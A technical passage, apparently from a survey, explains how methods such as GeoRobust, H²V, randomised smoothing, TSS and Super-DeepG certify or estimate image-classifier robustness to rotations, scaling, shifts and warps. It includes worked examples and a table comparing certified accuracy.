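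An enclosure can also prove that a classifier fails throughout a range, whereas an ordinary search finds individual failures. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to show that its adversarial examples still fool the classifier under every geometric transformation in a range.

### Dividing the range and estimating the slope

GeoRobust, a program by Wang, Xu and colleagues, needs only the network's scores. It rescales the search range to a cube with sides of length 1 and computes the margin at the centre. It then cuts the cube into thirds, tests the centres of the new boxes and decides which boxes to divide next.

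If a box has half-width σ and a margin of ℓ at its centre, and the Lipschitz constant is K, the lowest margin the box could contain is about ℓ − Kσ. K is unknown, so GeoRobust looks for boxes that could contain the lowest margin for at least one value of K. Suppose one box has a centre margin of 1.0 and a half-width of 1/2, and another has a centre margin of 0.4 and a half-width of 1/6. The larger box could contain the lower margin if K is above 1.8, and the smaller one could if K is below 1.8, so both are worth dividing. This rule comes from DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm from 1993. GeoRobust also divides some of the next-best boxes, because a graphics processor can test many pictures at once in little extra time.

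Every box gets its turn eventually, so without a limit on the number of divisions the search would approach the worst transformation. The theorem in the paper limits the remaining error after T rounds to

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where n is the number of parameters. With three parameters, halving this limit takes about eight times as many rounds. The formula contains the true K, however, which the program never learns, so it can't show when the search has gone far enough.

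To stop earlier, GeoRobust estimates a lower limit on the margin. It multiplies the steepest slope between tested points by half the sum of the side lengths of the box around the point with the lowest margin so far, then subtracts the product from that margin. If the result is positive, GeoRobust counts the picture as verified.

Because this Lipschitz constant is an estimate, the "verified" label is not a proof. The margin may be steeper between tested points than anywhere the program has checked. The estimate also covers only the box with the lowest margin so far, and the true minimum may lie in another box.

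For single transformations on MNIST and CIFAR10, GeoRobust made 244 queries per picture on average. Its settings allowed five rounds of cutting into thirds, which gives 3⁵ = 243 boxes, so it in effect tested a regular grid. For rotations up to 30 degrees, the grid points are about a quarter of a degree apart. A narrower range of failing angles could lie between two grid points without producing a steep slope at any tested angle. The finer grid of Yang and colleagues suggests that such failures are rare, but GeoRobust doesn't rule them out.

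The method searches efficiently. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it looked for the worst combination of rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. It verified 46% of pictures, using about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per picture. A grid search of 100,000 points also found no failure in 46% of pictures, but took 251 seconds per picture.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then compared 18 ImageNet classifiers over the same ranges. The best, a large vision transformer called BEiT, was correct on 85.6% of unaltered pictures. It remained correct on 65.6% of all pictures after the search, and the estimated limit was positive for 58.2%. The figures for the Swin transformer were 80.2%, 34.6% and 13.2%, so the program found neither a failure nor a positive limit for about a fifth of the pictures. An Inception-v3 trained against pixel attacks remained correct on 30.6% of pictures,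 only slightly more than the 28.2% for an ordinary Inception-v3.

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, a newer method that also works on large networks. It runs a single winding line, called a Hilbert curve, through the whole range of parameters, so the program has to search along only one dimension. However, the bound on the rate of change, called a Hölder condition, is weaker. With three parameters, two points separated by a thousandth of the curve's length can differ by about a tenth of the range, since the cube root of 0.001 is 0.1.

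H²V estimates the Hölder constant and refines it during the search, so it can settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that no failure exists. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio identify conditions under which the result is a proof. Outside those conditions they rely on extra safeguards, and they found no wrong results on a large set of benchmark problems. They ran H²V on ImageNet with vision transformers and networks from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152. Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound, which is fair when the conditions for a proof do not hold.

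### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote whose sensitivity is known in advance. It rotates the picture by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Engstrom and colleagues use a similar vote, but without a proof.

Suppose the network gives the correct label for a share p of the random angles, and suppose for now that rotations combine exactly. The vote then keeps its label under every rotation smaller than

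r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. With σ = 20 degrees and p = 0.9, the certified range is 25.6 degrees either way.

The formula comes from the worst-case network with the same p. That network is correct for every angle below some threshold t and wrong above it, so Φ(t/σ) = p. Turning the picture d degrees towards the wrong side lowers the share of correct answers to Φ((t − d)/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than t = σ Φ⁻¹(p). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other network with the same p can lose more correct answers under the same rotation. Φ⁻¹(p) therefore acts as the margin of the vote, and for any network it changes by at most 1/σ per degree.

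The program can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from random samples. If 1,000 random angles all give the correct label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies rotations of up to 49 degrees for σ = 20. With 10,000 samples, all correct, the limit would rise only to 64 degrees. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong in this example, and it applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network.

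Rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation interpolates pixel values. Fischer and colleagues bound this error and require each prediction in the vote to stay the same under any pixel change up to that size.

*TSS* draws random transformation parameters for changes such as Gaussian blur, where two blurs in succession equal one stronger blur. For rotation and scaling, it instead votes over copies with random pixel noise. The same formula then certifies a ball in pixel space with radius σ Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is now the strength of the noise. The program samples the range of angles densely, bounds the distance from any rotated picture to the nearest sampled one, and checks that the balls around the samples cover all the rotated pictures in between.

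The grid-margin argument also applies here, with a known rate of change. Suppose a picture moves at most 0.35 in pixel space per degree of rotation, and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart. Every rotated picture then lies within 0.0175 of a sample. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, certifying a ball of that radius requires p to exceed Φ(0.07), or 52.8%, at every sampled angle.

### Certified accuracy on larger networks

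The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each method certifies or verifies. Wang, Xu and colleagues compiled the figures for *TSS* and also ran GeoRobust on its pretrained CIFAR10 networks. All results on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, are for one seven-layer network.

| Method | Data and network | Range | Unaltered | Certified or verified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
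| Super-DeepG | CIFAR10, 5 layers | rotation 10° | 74 | 65 | 1.9 |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | rotation 5° | 59 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | scaling 2% | 59 | 36 | 4.3 |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | shear 2% | 59 | 48 | 3.2 |
| TSS | MNIST, 7 layers | rotation 50° | 99.4 | 97.4 | 17.7 |
| TSS | CIFAR10, ResNet-101 | rotation 10° | 83.2 | 70.6 | not given |
| TSS | CIFAR10, ResNet-101 | rotation 30° | 82.6 | 63.6 | not given |
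| GeoRobust | CIFAR10, ResNet-101 | rotation 10° | 84.0 | 74.8 | 0.7 |
| GeoRobust | CIFAR10, ResNet-101 | rotation 30° | 81.2 | 66.4 | 0.7 |

The higher figures for GeoRobust equal the accuracy that remained on the same networks after a grid search with up to 2,000 points. That accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, so the higher figures are not stronger guarantees. *TSS* gives lower figures because it has to cover every angle and allow for sampling error.

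*TSS* handles much larger networks than DeepG, which certified only 10.6% of CIFAR10 pictures in the same comparison for rotations up to 30 degrees. But *TSS* is slow, taking about 1,200 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture against a single transformation on a ResNet-50.

Super-DeepG's 2026 results are the strongest of these that rely on neither chance nor an estimated constant, but they still cover only small networks and small movements. On TinyImageNet, the true accuracy under the worst rotation of up to 5 degrees is between 18% and 59%. A grid search on the same images would lower the upper bound and show how much of the gap consists of real failures.

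Super-DeepG's proofs assume bilinear interpolation, so they do not cover an attacker who rotates images with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which exposed additional failures in tests by Gandikota and colleagues. Every row also covers only one transformation, although combinations cause more failures.

### Certificates for warps

Cutting the range into pieces is infeasible for free warps. A field that moves each pixel of a CIFAR10 photograph independently has 2,048 parameters, and halving the range of each would produce 2²⁰⁴⁸ pieces, a number with 617 digits. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, introduced earlier, instead bounds the pixel values directly.

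Suppose a white pixel (1) has a black neighbour (0), and a warp may move the white pixel's sampling point up to 0.3 pixels towards the black one. With bilinear interpolation, the white pixel's value stays between 0.7 and 1. A verifier can compute such an interval for every pixel and pass them all through the network together. If the warp must also be smooth, the values of neighbouring pixels are linked. For two white pixels, one directly above the other along a straight vertical edge, displacements that differ by at most 0.1 pixels give values that differ by at most 0.1. Adding these restrictions rules out many jagged images that the intervals alone would allow, which makes a proof more likely to succeed.

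*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) mentions work that extends smoothing to warps, using random vector fields of displacements in place of random angles. The large number of parameters limits what such a certificate guarantees. Suppose the noise is half a pixel in each displacement component, p = 0.99, and displacements add, which is only roughly true. The certified ℓ2 radius is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16 pixels, for all 2,048 components together. Shifting every pixel of a 1,024-pixel image sideways by one pixel gives a field of length √1024 = 32. The certificate would therefore cover uniform shifts of only about 0.036 pixels, although it would cover a shift of about 1.16 pixels if only one pixel moved.

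### Enlarging a certificate with known invariance

Schuchardt and Günnemann start from models whose design guarantees stability along an orbit, so they don't need to prove it. They use this invariance to strengthen a certificate against arbitrary changes, mainly for point clouds, where the changes move the points' coordinates.

Suppose smoothing has certified the label of a point cloud X within a ball of radius r, meaning for every change to the coordinates with total length below r. If the smoothed classifier is invariant to rotations and shifts, the certificate also covers every rotated or shifted copy of the clouds in that ball. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that, when the noise is equally strong in every direction, the smoothed classifier is invariant to rotations, shifts and reflections whenever the underlying network is.

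For shifts, checking whether an altered cloud lies in the enlarged region is simple. If Δ lists the displacements of the points and Δ̄ is their average, the condition is

‖Δ − Δ̄‖ < r,

with the average subtracted from each point's displacement. Take 100 points in a plane and move each one unit to the right. The total length of the change is √100 = 10, far outside a ball of radius 0.5, but subtracting the average leaves zero. If the points also wobble by a total of 0.3, the altered cloud is still inside the enlarged region. For rotations, the program first turns the altered cloud to match the original as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance.

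Schuchardt and Günnemann also derive the strongest certificate that follows from the invariance and p alone, by repeating the argument about the least favourable network but considering only invariant networks. For shifts, this certifies nothing beyond the enlarged region, because an invariant network's output doesn't depend on the average position and the noise in the remaining coordinates is still normal. For other invariances the best certificate can be much stronger, although in their experiments the simpler enlarged region came close to it when the noise was weak. The 2023 work on equivariant tasks extends the enlargement to models whose outputs transform with the input.

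All of this requires exact invariance, because a single rotated copy with a different label breaks the argument. Orbit mapping, for example, is not exactly invariant on real pixels, so its certificates can be enlarged only over transformations that leave its output exactly unchanged, rather than over all rotations.
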